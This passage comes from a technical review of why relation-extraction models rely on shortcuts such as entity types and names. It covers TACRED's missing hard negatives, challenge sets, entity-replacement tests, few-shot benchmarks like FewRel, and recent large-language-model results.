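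where N is the number of training examples. The excess is the average number of bits per example that the rule wastes compared with the best possible predictions. On a graph of cost against N, each rule is a straight line that starts at its own length and rises with its waste. The robust rule becomes cheaper than the shortcut when

N > (length of robust rule − length of shortcut) / (waste of shortcut − waste of robust rule)

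provided that it is longer and wastes less. Suppose the shortcut takes 100 bits to describe, while the robust rule takes 1,100 and wastes nothing. The robust rule then costs 1,100 bits however many examples there are, and the outcome depends on how much the shortcut wastes:

| Shortcut's waste per example | Shortcut's cost at 1,000 examples | Shortcut's cost at 10,000 examples | When the robust rule becomes cheaper |
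|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 100 | 100 | Never |
| 0.2 bits | 300 | 2,100 | After 5,000 examples |
| 0.67 bits | 770 | 6,800 | After about 1,500 examples |

With two equally common classes, a cue that is right about 97% of the time leaves roughly 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the class. The entity types leave 0.67 bits once "spouse" is added to "child" and "architect".

To apply the theory to a real network, Marty and colleagues estimated a rule's length by training networks on increasingly large samples in which only one cue predicted the label. At each sample size, they measured how many more bits the network needed to encode new labels than a fully trained network would, then added up the extra bits. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

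One experiment tested the theory on colored images of handwritten digits, which a small network had to sort into those below 5 and the rest. In one version, shape always gave the right answer and color gave it 75% of the time. Networks trained on few images relied on color. Those trained on more relied on shape, because the total penalty for color's mistakes kept growing with the extra data.

In a second version, extra data did harm. Marty and colleagues made 15% of the labels contradict the shape, which limited the shape rule to 85% accuracy. The images also came from two sources with opposite color codes, so color was useful only if the network could identify the source. A column of pixels at the edge of each image identified the source, but using it required memorizing 100 different patterns. The networks relied mainly on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but with much more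 data they switched to the pixel patterns, which could fail on images from a new source. So a network can use the robust rule only within a range of dataset sizes, relying on a simple shortcut when it has less data and a complicated one when it has more.

Marty and colleagues then varied how reliable and how complicated the cues were. The dataset sizes at which they predicted a switch had a correlation of 0.976 with those at which the networks switched. The theory predicts an abrupt switch because each of its candidate rules uses a separate set of cues, but the networks switched gradually. Because the method requires training many networks from scratch, the test was limited to simple images and small networks. A pretrained model may switch earlier, since it has already learned part of the robust rule.

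### Where the explanations differ

All of these accounts hold that a network relies on the cue that is easiest for it to use, but they measure ease differently. Shah and colleagues count the pieces of a decision boundary, Scimeca and colleagues count parameters, Puli and colleagues look at the size of the weights, and Marty and colleagues count the examples needed to learn the cue. These measures can rank the same cues differently. The two useful cues in Puli and colleagues' example each need only one threshold, so they are equally simple by Shah and colleagues' measure. They might still differ by Marty and colleagues' measure, which depends on the network and how it learns, because a network tends to learn a cue with larger values sooner.

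The accounts also differ on what should happen when a shortcut has exceptions. Under the description-length theory, the better rule eventually gives the shorter total description if there is enough data. Yet Shah and colleagues' networks kept using a cue that was right 95% of the time, although they had enough examples to learn a perfect one. This result is still compatible with the theory, because the switch might have required an even larger dataset. Gradient starvation could also explain it, because exceptions no longer produce much training signal once a network has memorized them. Puli and colleagues' theorem fits this explanation, since it applies only when the exceptions are few compared with the number of noise inputs that the model can use to memorize them.

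### More data or different data

The description-length theory has an implication for easy contrasts that Marty and colleagues did not test. If the shortcut classifies every training example correctly, no extra bits are needed to correct its errors, however many examples of the same kind are added. A million such examples would therefore favor the shortcut as much as a thousand. Hard negatives should change this, because the shortcut misclassifies them and correcting those errors takes extra bits.

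In the illustration above, the robust rule is 1,000 bits longer than the shortcut. When the shortcut leaves an example undecided between two equally likely classes, encoding its label takes one extra bit. The robust rule therefore gives a shorter total description after about 1,000 undecided examples, regardless of the number of easy ones. At an average of 0.67 extra bits per example, 1,500 examples are enough because about 1,000 of them are undecided. This calculation assumes that adding a class does not lengthen the robust rule, although it probably would.

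Gradient starvation leads to the same prediction. Under either account, though, the network should move only to the next simplest cue that works, which may be another shortcut. Scimeca and colleagues' networks, for example, turned to size when color stopped predicting the class.

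## How relation extraction models come to rely on entity types

In *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that models trained on TACRED often fail to check whether the marked entities are the ones the relation connects. This happens even though the dataset's "no relation" examples include some hard negatives, which might be expected to push a model away from a simple cue. They attribute the failure to how the dataset's makers chose which entity pairs to label.

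### Three rules that skip part of the sentence

One of their examples begins "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John" and later mentions John's wife, Mary. Suppose a model must decide whether a marked pair of entities has the relation "date of birth". Under the *type rule*, it accepts any person and date, whatever the sentence is about. Under the *event rule*, it accepts any pair of entities in a sentence about a birth. Under the *event-plus-type rule*, it accepts any person and date in a sentence about a birth. The table adds a second sentence, "Ed died in 1605", to separate the rules further.

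| Marked pair | Type rule | Event rule | Event plus type | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed, 1561 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ed, Mary | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ed, 1605 | Yes | No | No | No |
| John, 1561 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The combined rule fails only on the last pair, where it assigns Ed's birth year to his father. To avoid this mistake, a model has to identify whose birth the sentence describes.

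The type rule works best when no other relation connects the same pair of entity types. In TACRED, only "religion" connects a person and a religion. Rosenman and colleagues ran a RoBERTa model trained on TACRED on 21,284 Wikipedia sentences that name a person and a religion. It assigned the relation "religion" to 8,156 of them, or 38%. When they checked a random sample of 100 of these answers, 42 were wrong. If the sample is representative, the model gave someone the wrong religion, or one that the sentence didn't state, about 3,400 times. But the model can't have been using the type rule alone, because that rule would have accepted all 21,284 sentences.

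### The negatives that TACRED lacks

John and 1561 are a hard negative for "date of birth", and labeling that pair "no relation" would penalize a model for using the event-plus-type rule during training. Annotators rarely labeled such pairs. Most pairs of entities in ordinary text are unrelated, so labeling random pairs would waste much of the annotators' time. TACRED's sampling therefore favored pairs that were likely to be related. If a sentence gave someone's date of birth, annotators were much more likely to label that person and that date than a mismatched pair. As a result, most "no relation" examples come from sentences in which no other pair has a relation of interest either.

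The sentence about Ed contains three person-date pairs, since Ed, John and Mary can each be paired with 1561. The event-plus-type rule gets one right and two wrong when all three pairs are labeled, but it makes no errors when only the Ed-1561 pair is labeled. In that case, the longer rule, which also identifies whose birth it was, has no advantage.

TACRED has few negatives of the right kind, such as the earlier example that pairs Baldwin with Barger's title. According to Rosenman and colleagues, only 17.2% of TACRED's sentences have more than one labeled pair, and only 3.46% have pairs with different labels. (Their introduction gives 17.2% as the share of type-compatible pairs that have a label, so it's unclear which this figure measures.) They recommend that annotators who label one pair in a sentence also label every other pair that has the same entity types.

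Models also make errors on other datasets when a sentence contains several entities of one type. In *HacRED*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) examined the errors of several strong models. One sentence mentions Joseph Bastianich, who owns a restaurant with his mother, Lidia, and the chef Mario Batali. A model predicted a parent–child relation for a pair that the dataset labels as unrelated, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that the word "mother" caused the error. On the WebNLG dataset, 34% of the errors involved several entities of the same type, compared with 2% of a random sample of test examples. But on DuIE, a Chinese dataset that they consider closer to practical use, such cases were barely more common among the errors (21%) than in the random sample (19%).

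### A test set of mismatched pairs

To find out how widely models use the event-plus-type rule, Rosenman and colleagues needed many sentences where the rule fails. They fine-tuned SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, on TACRED and ran it on more than 10 million Wikipedia sentences. Then they looked for sentences in which it had assigned the same relation to at least two pairs of entities, because at least one of those answers was probably wrong. They drew 100 such sentences for each of 30 relations, and two of the researchers decided for every candidate pair whether the relation held. The resulting challenge set has 3,000 sentences and 10,844 pairs, and the relation holds for 4,819 of the pairs.

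They tested four models trained on TACRED and three trained to answer questions. The table gives each model's accuracy on the two kinds of pair.

| Model | Training | Relation holds | Relation does not hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT | TACRED | 89.7% | 42.5% |
| BERT | TACRED | 70.0% | 64.8% |
| KnowBERT | TACRED | 84.2% | 62.9% |
| RoBERTa | TACRED | 82.9% | 65.3% |
| SpanBERT | Question answering | 71.5% | 78.7% |
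| BERT | Question answering | 62.9% | 70.9% |
| ALBERT | Question answering | 71.5% | 78.8% |

SpanBERT's 42.5% is worse than random guessing, partly because the researchers picked sentences that this same model had probably gotten wrong. They didn't use the other three TACRED models to pick sentences, yet those models still accepted more than a third of the mismatched pairs. That is better evidence that the problem is general, although models with similar training probably make some of the same mistakes. The test sentences were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't measure how often the models err on ordinary text.

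For the question-answering models, the researchers turned each relation into two questions. To test whether Mark founded FB, they asked "Who founded FB?" and "What did Mark found?", and counted the relation as present if the model answered either question with the right entity. This requires a model to pick an entity, not just recognize that someone founded something. All three models did better on the mismatched pairs than on the true ones.

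Part of that improvement is a trade-off. BERT trained on question answering rejected more mismatched pairs than BERT trained on TACRED, but it also missed more true ones, and its overall accuracy was only slightly higher, at 67.4% against 67.1%. SpanBERT's overall accuracy rose much more, from 63.5% to 75.5%. The models differed in both task and training data, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two. The question-answering data, SQuAD 2.0, includes questions that the accompanying text does not answer, which may have taught the models to reject plausible but wrong matches.

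On TACRED itself the question-answering models did worse. Their F1 scores were between 52.0% and 61.4%, while the TACRED models scored between 67.5% and 71.5%. The F1 score combines *precision*, the share of the relations a model reports that are correct, with *recall*, the share of true relations that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A ranking by TACRED score would therefore have put the models that were better at rejecting mismatched pairs at the bottom.

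### Training on half of the challenge set

Rosenman and colleagues then added about half of the challenge set to the TACRED training data and tested the models on the other half. The 5,504 added examples equaled only 8% of the original training set. Accuracy on mismatched pairs rose from 41.6% to 83.4% for SpanBERT, from 68.0% to 82.6% for RoBERTa, and from 63.7% to 72.7% for BERT. SpanBERT's accuracy on true pairs fell from 89.5% to 85.7%. Scores on the ordinary TACRED test hardly changed, except that BERT's rose by 2.4 points.

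So the models needed relatively few examples to learn to tell these pairs apart, which fits the idea that the original training data did little to reward this distinction. But the same model had selected the sentences in both the training and test halves, for the same 30 relations and from the same encyclopedia. A model might have learned another shortcut that works on sentences of this kind, such as pairing a date with the nearest person. Testing it on mismatched pairs from a different source, or on pairs that a different model had found, would help to rule this out.

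### What names and types reveal

A mismatched pair has suitable types and appears in a sentence that mentions the relation, so a model that gets it wrong could be relying on either cue. In *Learning from Context or Names?*, Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020) separated the sources of information by training models with some sources removed from the input. The table shows BERT's F1 scores on TACRED.

| Input | F1 |
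|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 68.3% |
| Sentence with each name replaced by its type | 68.6% |
| Sentence with both names masked and no types | 57.0% |
| The two names alone | 46.6% |
| The two types alone | 27.7% |

Replacing entity names with their types did not lower the score, but removing both lowered it by more than 11 points. Peng and colleagues conclude that most of the useful information in a name is the entity's type. A model given only the types does poorly because many relations hold between the same types of entities, and the types don't indicate whether a sentence states any relation at all.

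They also examined sentences that BERT misclassified only when the entities were masked. In 42% of these, the wording clearly stated the relation but the model still missed it, so with the full sentence it may have been relying on the entities to make up for misreading the wording. In another 31%, even a person could not tell the relation without the names. The remaining 27% became ambiguous, for example because the masked place could have been a country or a state. The entities therefore supplied information that the rest of the sentence lacked in 58% of the cases.

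How much the names reveal depends on the dataset. On Wiki80, which has 80 relations, the two names alone gave an accuracy of 78.1%, compared with 91.3% for the whole sentence. In ChemProt, every relation is between a chemical and a protein, so the types can't distinguish one relation from another. Names alone gave an F1 of 46.3%, while sentences with the names masked gave 77.7%, close to the 79.2% for whole sentences. The argument about easy contrasts predicts this difference between the datasets, although they also differ in subject and size.

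A model given only the names has nothing else to use, so its score indicates how much information the names contain. A model given the whole sentence might use less of that information. Measuring what it uses requires changing the entities after training and checking whether its answers change.

### Replacing the entities

Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023), in *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, replaced the names of people and organizations in TACRED's test sentences with others of the same type from Wikipedia. They report that F1 scores fell by 30% to 50%. The score of LUKE, a model pretrained to represent entities as well as words, fell from 72.7% to 45.0%, a relative drop of 38%, although the paper's table gives 44%.

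These figures are close to a worst case, because whenever a model still answered correctly, the researchers replaced the names again, up to 200 times. A model that fails on one of 200 sets of names may answer correctly on most of the others.

LUKE correctly identified the parent–child relation in a sentence that described Assaf Ramon as the son of the astronaut Ilan Ramon. After the researchers changed the names to Aaron Morgan and Ángel Guillermo Heredia Hernández, it predicted "no relation", although the sentence still contained the words "the son of". This may be because the two men no longer shared a surname. Surnames are reasonable evidence of whether people are related, but they should not outweigh an explicit statement.

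This test measures reliance on names. A model that used only types would pass it perfectly, so a high score does not rule out the type rule. Wang, Hooi and colleagues included a version of another model that received types but no names, and its F1 was 60.9% before the replacement and 61.3% after.

Nolano, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials*, varied the types as well. They tested six models, one of them in two versions, with several kinds of replacement. Their headline result is an average fall in F1 of 48.5%, from 68.0% to 35.0%, but that average mixes tests of very different kinds. These are the scores when they replaced both entities:

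| Replacement | Average F1 | LUKE's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Entities from sentences with the same relation | 48.1% | 64.9% |
| Same type, from sentences with other relations | 39.2% | 57.3% |
| Different type | 16.0% | 31.7% |
| A mask in place of each name | 14.5% | 27.7% |

With types unchanged, LUKE lost about 20% of its score, roughly half as much as in the test with up to 200 attempts. Changing the types as well lowered the score by another 26 points. This suggests types matter a good deal, but the drop isn't a clean measure of their effect, because the new sentences can be absurd. In one example, "Stratolaunch painted the Berlin Wall", an aerospace company has become the painter. A model could fail on this sentence because the types are wrong or because it has never seen anything like it.

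Nolano and colleagues reject the idea that types drive the errors. They found that the models' new answers usually weren't relations that fit the new types. Most often the models answered "no relation". This is good evidence against the pure type rule, under which a model would choose some relation that fits. It is weaker evidence against the event-plus-type rule, because a model that requires both a matching event and matching types should also answer "no relation" when, for example, a sentence is about painting and the marked entities are a company and a wall.

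A newer test confirms that models rely on entity names even when TACRED's labeling errors are corrected. In *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, He, Chu and colleagues (2025) replaced entities with others of the same type, choosing names that revealed as little as possible about the relation and kept the sentence natural. LUKE's F1 fell from 70.8% to 44.4% on TACRED, and from 88.9% to 39.4% on Re-TACRED, a version with corrected labels. Training on sentences with replaced names, a form of the counterfactual editing discussed later, recovered much of the loss. The experiment did not test whether the model had stopped relying on types, because every replacement kept the original entity's type.

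### When types are legitimate evidence

A person can't be the capital of a country, so a reader can correctly rule out "capital of" when one of the entities is a person. Many researchers therefore give models more information about types. *Rethinking the Role of Entity Type in Relation Classification* (Dai, Karimi and Wan, 2023) compared ways of doing this on six datasets. Inserting the type next to each name worked best on average, raising the average F1 from 84.7% to 86.1% and the F1 on TACRED from 70.2% to 73.9%. On test examples whose entities had not appeared in training, F1 rose from 80.6% to 84.0%, which is more than the average gain. This makes sense because a model has no memorized facts about a new name but can still use its type.

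Replacing the names with their types, as Peng and colleagues did, had mixed results. The resulting model scored higher than the model without types on TACRED but four points lower on Re-TACRED. So the names can contain useful information beyond the type, and hiding them removes it.

Dai and colleagues also mention a reason to doubt some of the gains. Earlier researchers had found that entity types helped less on a cleaned test set than on a noisy one, and suspected that some annotators had chosen relations from the entities without reading the sentence. A model that did the same would be marked correct whenever it matched those annotators' labels.

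In the experiments above, human annotators supplied the types. In practice, another model has to predict them, and the one Dai and colleagues trained was right only about 71% of the time on TACRED. To see how much such errors matter, they gave 10% of the entities in the test data a wrong type. The F1 of the model with inserted types fell by 6.3 points on TACRED and 9.1 on Re-TACRED. On two other datasets, it fell by at most 1.2 points even when half of the entities had a wrong type.

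They explain the difference by how closely relations and types go together in each dataset, which they measure with *pointwise mutual information*:

PMI(r, e) = log [ N(r, e) × N / (N(r) × N(e)) ]

Here N is the number of examples, N(r) is the number with relation r, N(e) is the number with the pair of types e, and N(r, e) is the number with both. A value of zero means knowing the types doesn't change the probability of that relation. In the earlier example with 100 "child" sentences and 100 "architect" sentences, the value for "child" and two people is log 2, or 0.69. Adding 100 "spouse" sentences lowers it to log 1.5, or 0.41. In the two datasets where wrong types did little harm, the values clustered around zero.

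In one TACRED example, a sentence gives "Alico" as another name for the American Life Insurance Company. The model identified this relation when the input included the correct entity types or none. When the input wrongly labeled Alico as a person, the model instead predicted that Alico was a senior member or employee of the company, despite what the sentence stated.

Types become a shortcut when a model treats them as sufficient, as the image networks did with the elephant's skin texture. A model that rejects "date of birth" for two people uses types properly. If it accepts "date of birth" for John and 1561 because the types fit and someone in the sentence was born, it uses them as part of a shortcut. The same model can do both, so its overall reliance on types doesn't show whether it takes the shortcut. A better test keeps the types fixed and varies whether the relation holds, as the challenge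 set does.

A model can also be trained to use types without depending on them completely. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) describes a training method for small language models that includes the types in 80% of the prompts for which they are available and omits them from the rest. The model can then use the types but is also trained to work without them.

### Do large language models do the same?

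Most of the models above are small by current standards and fine-tuned on a particular dataset. A large language model can classify relations from instructions alone, so it doesn't have to inherit the gaps in TACRED's annotation. Yet studies from 2025 and 2026 report that large language models make similar errors.

*Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* (2025) found that language models remained reasonably accurate on related pairs but often invented relations for unrelated ones. SpanBERT showed the same imbalance on the challenge set. In biomedical text, *ANCHOR-RE* (2026) lists cases in which a sentence contains two entities and a verb that suggests a relation, but the entities don't have that relation. The models in that study were given instructions but no training examples for the task, so sparse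 annotation in a training set like TACRED can't be the only cause of such errors. A prompt that asks which relation connects two entities might also encourage a model to find one.

Fine-tuning a larger model does not guarantee that what it learns about a relation transfers to other datasets. In *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?*, Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on biographical relations. After training on a revised version of TACRED, it scored an F1 of 0.82 on that dataset and 0.62 on NYT, which consists of newspaper text. After training on NYT, it scored 0.87 there but only 0.45 on the revised TACRED, below the 0.58 it achieved with instructions alone. Arzt and colleagues mainly blame NYT's automatically generated labels. For example, one sentence is labeled "place of birth" although it reports only that a man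 died in Warsaw. They did not test whether the model relied on entity types, but they note that current benchmarks lack hard negatives, such as sentences that contain "born" or "died" without stating the relation in question.

There is some evidence that large language models do better. *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026) compared large and small language models on academic articles and found that the large ones made fewer errors of several kinds, including mistakes about the direction of a relation and about what an entity means in context. The size of the improvement varied across models and datasets.

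Research on other tasks is mixed on how much large models depend on names. *MemoReason* (2026) tested how well models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, reason about documents, and reports significantly worse reasoning when real entities are replaced with fictitious ones. In question answering, however, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that four of five models followed a single passage at least 94% of the time when it contradicted what they had learned in training. Stating what a passage says is easier than reasoning through a document, which could account for part of the difference.

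Neither result concerns entity types. A direct test would give current models every pair of people in a sentence about a marriage, or pair each person with each date in a sentence about a birth, and compare the models' accuracy on the true and mismatched pairs.

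## New relations that share the same entity types

Few-shot relation classification tests whether a model can recognise a relation it never saw in training when given only a few labeled sentences as examples. FewRel, a dataset designed for this task, has 100 relations, with 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing, so the relations in validation and test questions are always new to the model.

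The questions come in episodes. In a *5-way 5-shot* episode, the model receives five example sentences for each of five relations, then must assign each further sentence, called a query, to one of those relations. A common method is the Prototypical Network described earlier, which averages each relation's examples into a prototype and assigns a query to the relation with the most similar one. If the encoder mostly records entity types, the prototypes of "mother" and "spouse" are nearly identical, and the choice between them is close to arbitrary.

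### Why random episodes hide the problem

Three of the 16 validation relations connect two people: "mother", "child" and "spouse". Suppose a model classifies the other 13 perfectly but can only guess among these three. For a "spouse" query, the other four relations in the episode come at random from the remaining 15. In 52.4% of episodes they include neither "mother" nor "child", so the model gets the answer right automatically. In 41.9% they include one of the two, and it is right half the time. In the remaining 5.7% they include both, and it is right a third of the time. Its expected accuracy on these queries is

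0.524 × 1 + 0.419 × 1/2 + 0.057 × 1/3 = 0.752

Only 3 in 16 queries concern these relations, so its overall accuracy is

1 − 3/16 × (1 − 0.752) = 0.954

A model that can't tell a mother from a spouse could therefore score about 95%.

Training episodes have the same weakness. A given pair of the 64 training relations appears together in only about one in 200 five-relation episodes, so training rarely penalizes a model for confusing the two.

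### Ranking a mixed pool of sentences

Real models turned out to have this fault. In *Towards Realistic Few-Shot Relation Extraction*, Brody, Wu and Benton (2021) trained several models on FewRel, and the better ones scored about 95% in ordinary 5-way 5-shot episodes. They then tried a test closer to searching a large collection of text. They pooled 50 sentences from each of the 16 validation relations, 800 in total. For each relation, they made a prototype from five examples, ranked the pool by similarity to it, and counted how many of the top 50 sentences expressed the relation, averaging the results over ten draws of examples.

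The RoBERTa model they studied most closely scored above 90% on seven relations, including military rank (98.0%) and voice type (96.8%). It did worse on the family relations:

| Relation | Correct sentences in top 50 | Other sentences in top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | 84.2% | Spouse 12.8%, child 3.0% |
| Child | 75.6% | Spouse 23.8%, mother 0.6% |
| Spouse | 50.8% | Mother 41.2%, child 8.0% |

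Each row adds up to 100%, so every sentence in these top 50s came from one of the three person–person relations. A model that used only entity types would have put the 150 family sentences first in random order and scored about 33%. RoBERTa did better than that on all three relations, so it had also learned something else, possibly wording or another cue such as whether a name is a woman's.

Some low scores arise because the relations overlap. The relation between a place and a nearby body of water scored 51.8%, and all of its errors were sentences about bridges, roads or tunnels and the obstacles they cross. A bridge over a river is also near that river. Brody and colleagues consider such confusions justified, but overlap does not explain confusing mothers with spouses, which people easily tell apart.

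They ran the same kind of test on TACRED, still with a model trained only on FewRel, and found similar confusions among dates and places:

| TACRED relation | Correct sentences in top 50 | Most common confusions |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 43.2% | Children 31.0%, parents 9.8% |
| Parents | 62.2% | Spouse 20.0%, other family 8.6% |
| Date of birth | 77.2% | Date of death 22.8% |
| Date of death | 62.4% | Date of birth 35.6% |
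| City of birth | 52.8% | State of birth 13.2%, city of death 11.4% |
| Founding date | 72.6% | Dissolution date 27.2% |
| Dissolution date | 50.6% | Founding date 48.2% |
| Headquarters city | 59.6% | Headquarters state 40.0% |
| Headquarters state | 68.2% | Headquarters city 30.8% |

When the model searched for people's employers, 47% of its top 50 results were schools they had attended and 44% were employers. Shared types don't explain every error, since 24% of the top 50 for "cause of death" were sentences labeled "date of death". These two relations share an event but not a type signature, so this error looks more like a result of the event rule from the previous section.

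Brody and colleagues suspected that their sentence representation might be why the model confused similar relations. It joined the vectors at the two markers that precede the entities, which could favor information about the entities. They tried a single vector for the whole sentence, a combination of the two representations, and masking the entities, but none of these helped significantly. They infer that the model was still getting the entity types indirectly, since the rest of the sentence can reveal that both entities are people. The result also fits the argument about easy contrasts, because a new representation doesn't change which distinctions help the model in its training episodes.

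### Adding similar relations to the training data

Following Rosenman and colleagues' success with added challenge examples, Brody and colleagues then added all of TACRED's person relations to FewRel's training set. They tested the model on TACRED's organization relations, which it had never seen.

| Organization relation | FewRel only | With TACRED person relations |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters city | 59.6% | 84.4% |
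| Headquarters state | 68.2% | 92.4% |
| Founding date | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| Dissolution date | 50.6% | 57.3% |

They conclude that the harder examples made the model use more than entity types. But the added data and the test data both came from TACRED, so part of the gain may come from training on similar newswire and web text.

Accuracy on FewRel's validation episodes also rose, from 95.18% to 96.16%. Familiarity with TACRED's text is a less likely explanation for this gain, but this test is also flawed, because the added data included the relations the model had confused. TACRED's person relations include spouses, parents and children.

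Familiarity with the text also can't easily explain why the two headquarters relations gained about 24 points each while founding date gained only 2, since all three come from TACRED. A likelier reason is that the added relations include city and state of birth, death and residence. A model trained on these has to learn to tell a city from a state, which is what it needs to separate the two headquarters relations. Since this is a finer distinction between entity types, the biggest gains may come from the model getting better at using types rather than learning to rely on them less.

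Founding and dissolution dates are a better test because both relations link an organization to a date, so only the context distinguishes them. They gained 2.2 and 6.7 points, even though the added data included the similar contrast between dates of birth and death. An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing the effects of adding two equal-sized sets of TACRED data, one with relations that share entity types and one without, and excluding the city and state relations from both.

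### Making hard episodes count for more

Another approach keeps the same training relations but gives more weight to episodes whose relations are similar. Han, Cheng and Lu (2021), in *Exploring Task Difficulty for Few-Shot Relation Extraction*, began by measuring how much harder such episodes are. In each hard episode, the model had to choose among "mother", "child" and "spouse" after one example of each. The easy episodes used "crosses", "constellation" and "military rank". Guessing would give 33.3% accuracy.

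| Model | Random relations | Easy relations | Hard relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Network with BERT | 87.4% | 98.5% | 35.6% |
| BERT-PAIR, which compares sentences in pairs | 91.1% | 99.8% | 38.2% |
| HCRP, their own model | 93.9% | 99.9% | 62.4% |

The first two models did little better than guessing. A single example gives a model little information and can mislead it. In one episode, the only example of "spouse" describes a man as the son of the figure skaters Don Fraser and Candace Jones. The sentence does not state that the skaters are married, and the word "son" suggests a different relation.

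HCRP multiplies the usual loss by two weights:

L = −s · (1 − p)^γ · log p

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct relation. With γ = 1, as in their experiments, the factor 1 − p halves the loss when p is 0.5 but cuts it to a hundredth when p is 0.99. Easy queries therefore have even less influence than usual. The other weight, s, applies to a whole episode and is larger when its relations have similar representations. In one batch of four episodes, the one with "performer", "director", "characters", "composer" and "publisher" received a weight of 0.29, while one with a more varied set received 0.19. (Brody and colleagues state that FewRel's training data has no easily confused relations, but "director" and "composer" both seem to connect a work with a person.)

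In ordinary 5-way 1-shot episodes, HCRP scored 90.9% with both weights and 89.0% with neither. Each weight alone added about half a point. Han, Cheng and Lu did not repeat this comparison on the hard episodes, so it's unclear how much the weights contributed to its 62.4% there. HCRP also uses a name and description of each relation, such as "female parent of the subject" for "mother", which a standard Prototypical Network doesn't. When a relation's only example is ambiguous, the description could easily matter more than the weights.

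*Confusion-aware training* uses the model's own mistakes instead. *Learning to Decouple Relations* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2020) collects the sentences that the model misclassifies at each training step. It then trains a second output to predict the model's incorrect labels, and adds a loss term that pushes the two outputs apart. This is meant to teach the model explicitly what makes a sentence look like the wrong relation. The full model also uses grammar and word positions to focus on words connected to the marked entities, because a sentence about a married couple may mention their son and nephew too.

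Removing confusion-aware training lowered overall accuracy by between 0.4 and 1.8 points. On the three family relations, the full model averaged 83% in 5-way 5-shot episodes, compared with 81% without confusion-aware training and 77% for a basic Prototypical Network. (The paper calls one of the three "uncle–nephew", but its Wikidata number is that of "child".)

These figures count only sentences that the model assigned to one of the three relations. They look better than they are, because the guessing model described above would score 75% if the episodes were random, as they usually are. On that assumption, the basic network was barely better than guessing, and the full method closed about a third of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. The method can learn only from confusions that occur in training, and random episodes produce few confusions between relations that share the same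 entity types.

*Efficient Information Extraction in Few-Shot Relation Classification through Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024) reports 87.1% accuracy in 5-way 1-shot episodes but notes that its model tends to misclassify the same three relations, "spouse", "mother" and "child". One difficult sentence describes Fridolin Weber as the father of Mozart's wife, Constanze. The marked pair is Constanze and Mozart, and one version of the model answered "mother" instead of "spouse".

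### When most sentences state none of the relations

In the episodes described so far, one of the candidate relations is always correct. *FewRel 2.0* (2019) added a "none of the above" answer, because most sentences in ordinary text express none of the relations a user is looking for. This answer is hard to learn in a few-shot setting because its meaning changes with each new set of candidates. *Revisiting Few-shot Relation Classification* turned TACRED into a few-shot benchmark that keeps its uneven mix of relations. In 5-way 1-shot episodes, that paper's main model scored an F1 of about 78% on FewRel 2.0 but 12.4% on the TACRED version.

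In *Towards Realistic Few-Shot Relation Extraction*, Alam, Islam and colleagues (2024) built two more benchmarks in the same way, from newspaper text and Wikipedia, and tested six methods on all three. No method was best everywhere. They also included a baseline that uses only entity types. It picks a candidate relation whose example has the same types as the query, chooses at random if several fit, and answers "none of the above" if none does. On the newspaper benchmark with one example per relation, this baseline beat all but one of the methods.

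On TACRED, the baseline found 91% of the true relations, but only 5.7% of its answers were correct. If two candidates had often shared the correct types, the baseline would have had to guess between them and would have missed many more true relations. So even this benchmark seldom requires a model to choose between relations like "mother" and "spouse". Most of its difficulty comes from queries whose entity types fit a candidate relation that the sentence doesn't state.

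Scores on the TACRED benchmark have since improved but remain low:

| Method, with one labeled example per relation | F1 |
|---|---|
| Entity types only | 10.7% |
| Grammatical rules with a neural network for inexact matches | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with added examples | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-14B with added examples | 39.4% |

The results for Qwen3, a family of language models, come from *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning* (Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco, 2026). Chakma and colleagues first discarded every candidate relation whose entity types didn't fit the query, which removed 86% of the candidates, and then asked the model whether each remaining relation held. Matching types was therefore necessary but not sufficient, and this raised precision with little loss of recall. Some of the added examples came from the language model,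 and others came from web text in which a similar grammatical path connects the two entities. All of them were meant to express the relation. They did not try adding hard negatives, such as a "spouse" sentence marked as a wrong answer for "mother".

Large models also still confuse similar relations. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Answer Lies Within*, gave models pairs of sentences without any relation names and asked whether both expressed the same relation. On a sample of the TACRED benchmark, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 21.3% and DeepSeek-V3 reached 36.4%, though much stronger models have appeared since these two came out in 2024. The score of a smaller model, Phi-4, rose from 10.4% to 31.1% when it was prompted to summarise each sentence and identify the phrases that carry the relation. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and explanations using relevant phrases raised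 Phi-4's score to 37.3%.

One error that Guo and colleagues describe is confusing the city of an organization's headquarters with the country, much like the confusion between city and state that Brody and colleagues found. Guo and colleagues attribute the error to the test presenting one example at a time. A model that sees only an example of "country of headquarters" may reasonably take the relation to be "place of headquarters" and accept a city. Showing the model both relations together would make the distinction clearer, but when Chakma and colleagues put all five candidates in one prompt, scores fell, and the smaller models in particular misspelled relation names or invented new ones.

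## Forgetting when an analogous relation arrives later

A few-shot question can present "mother" and "spouse" together, but in continual relation extraction, the model learns one of them first and may not encounter the other until several rounds later, when most of the original training sentences are no longer available.

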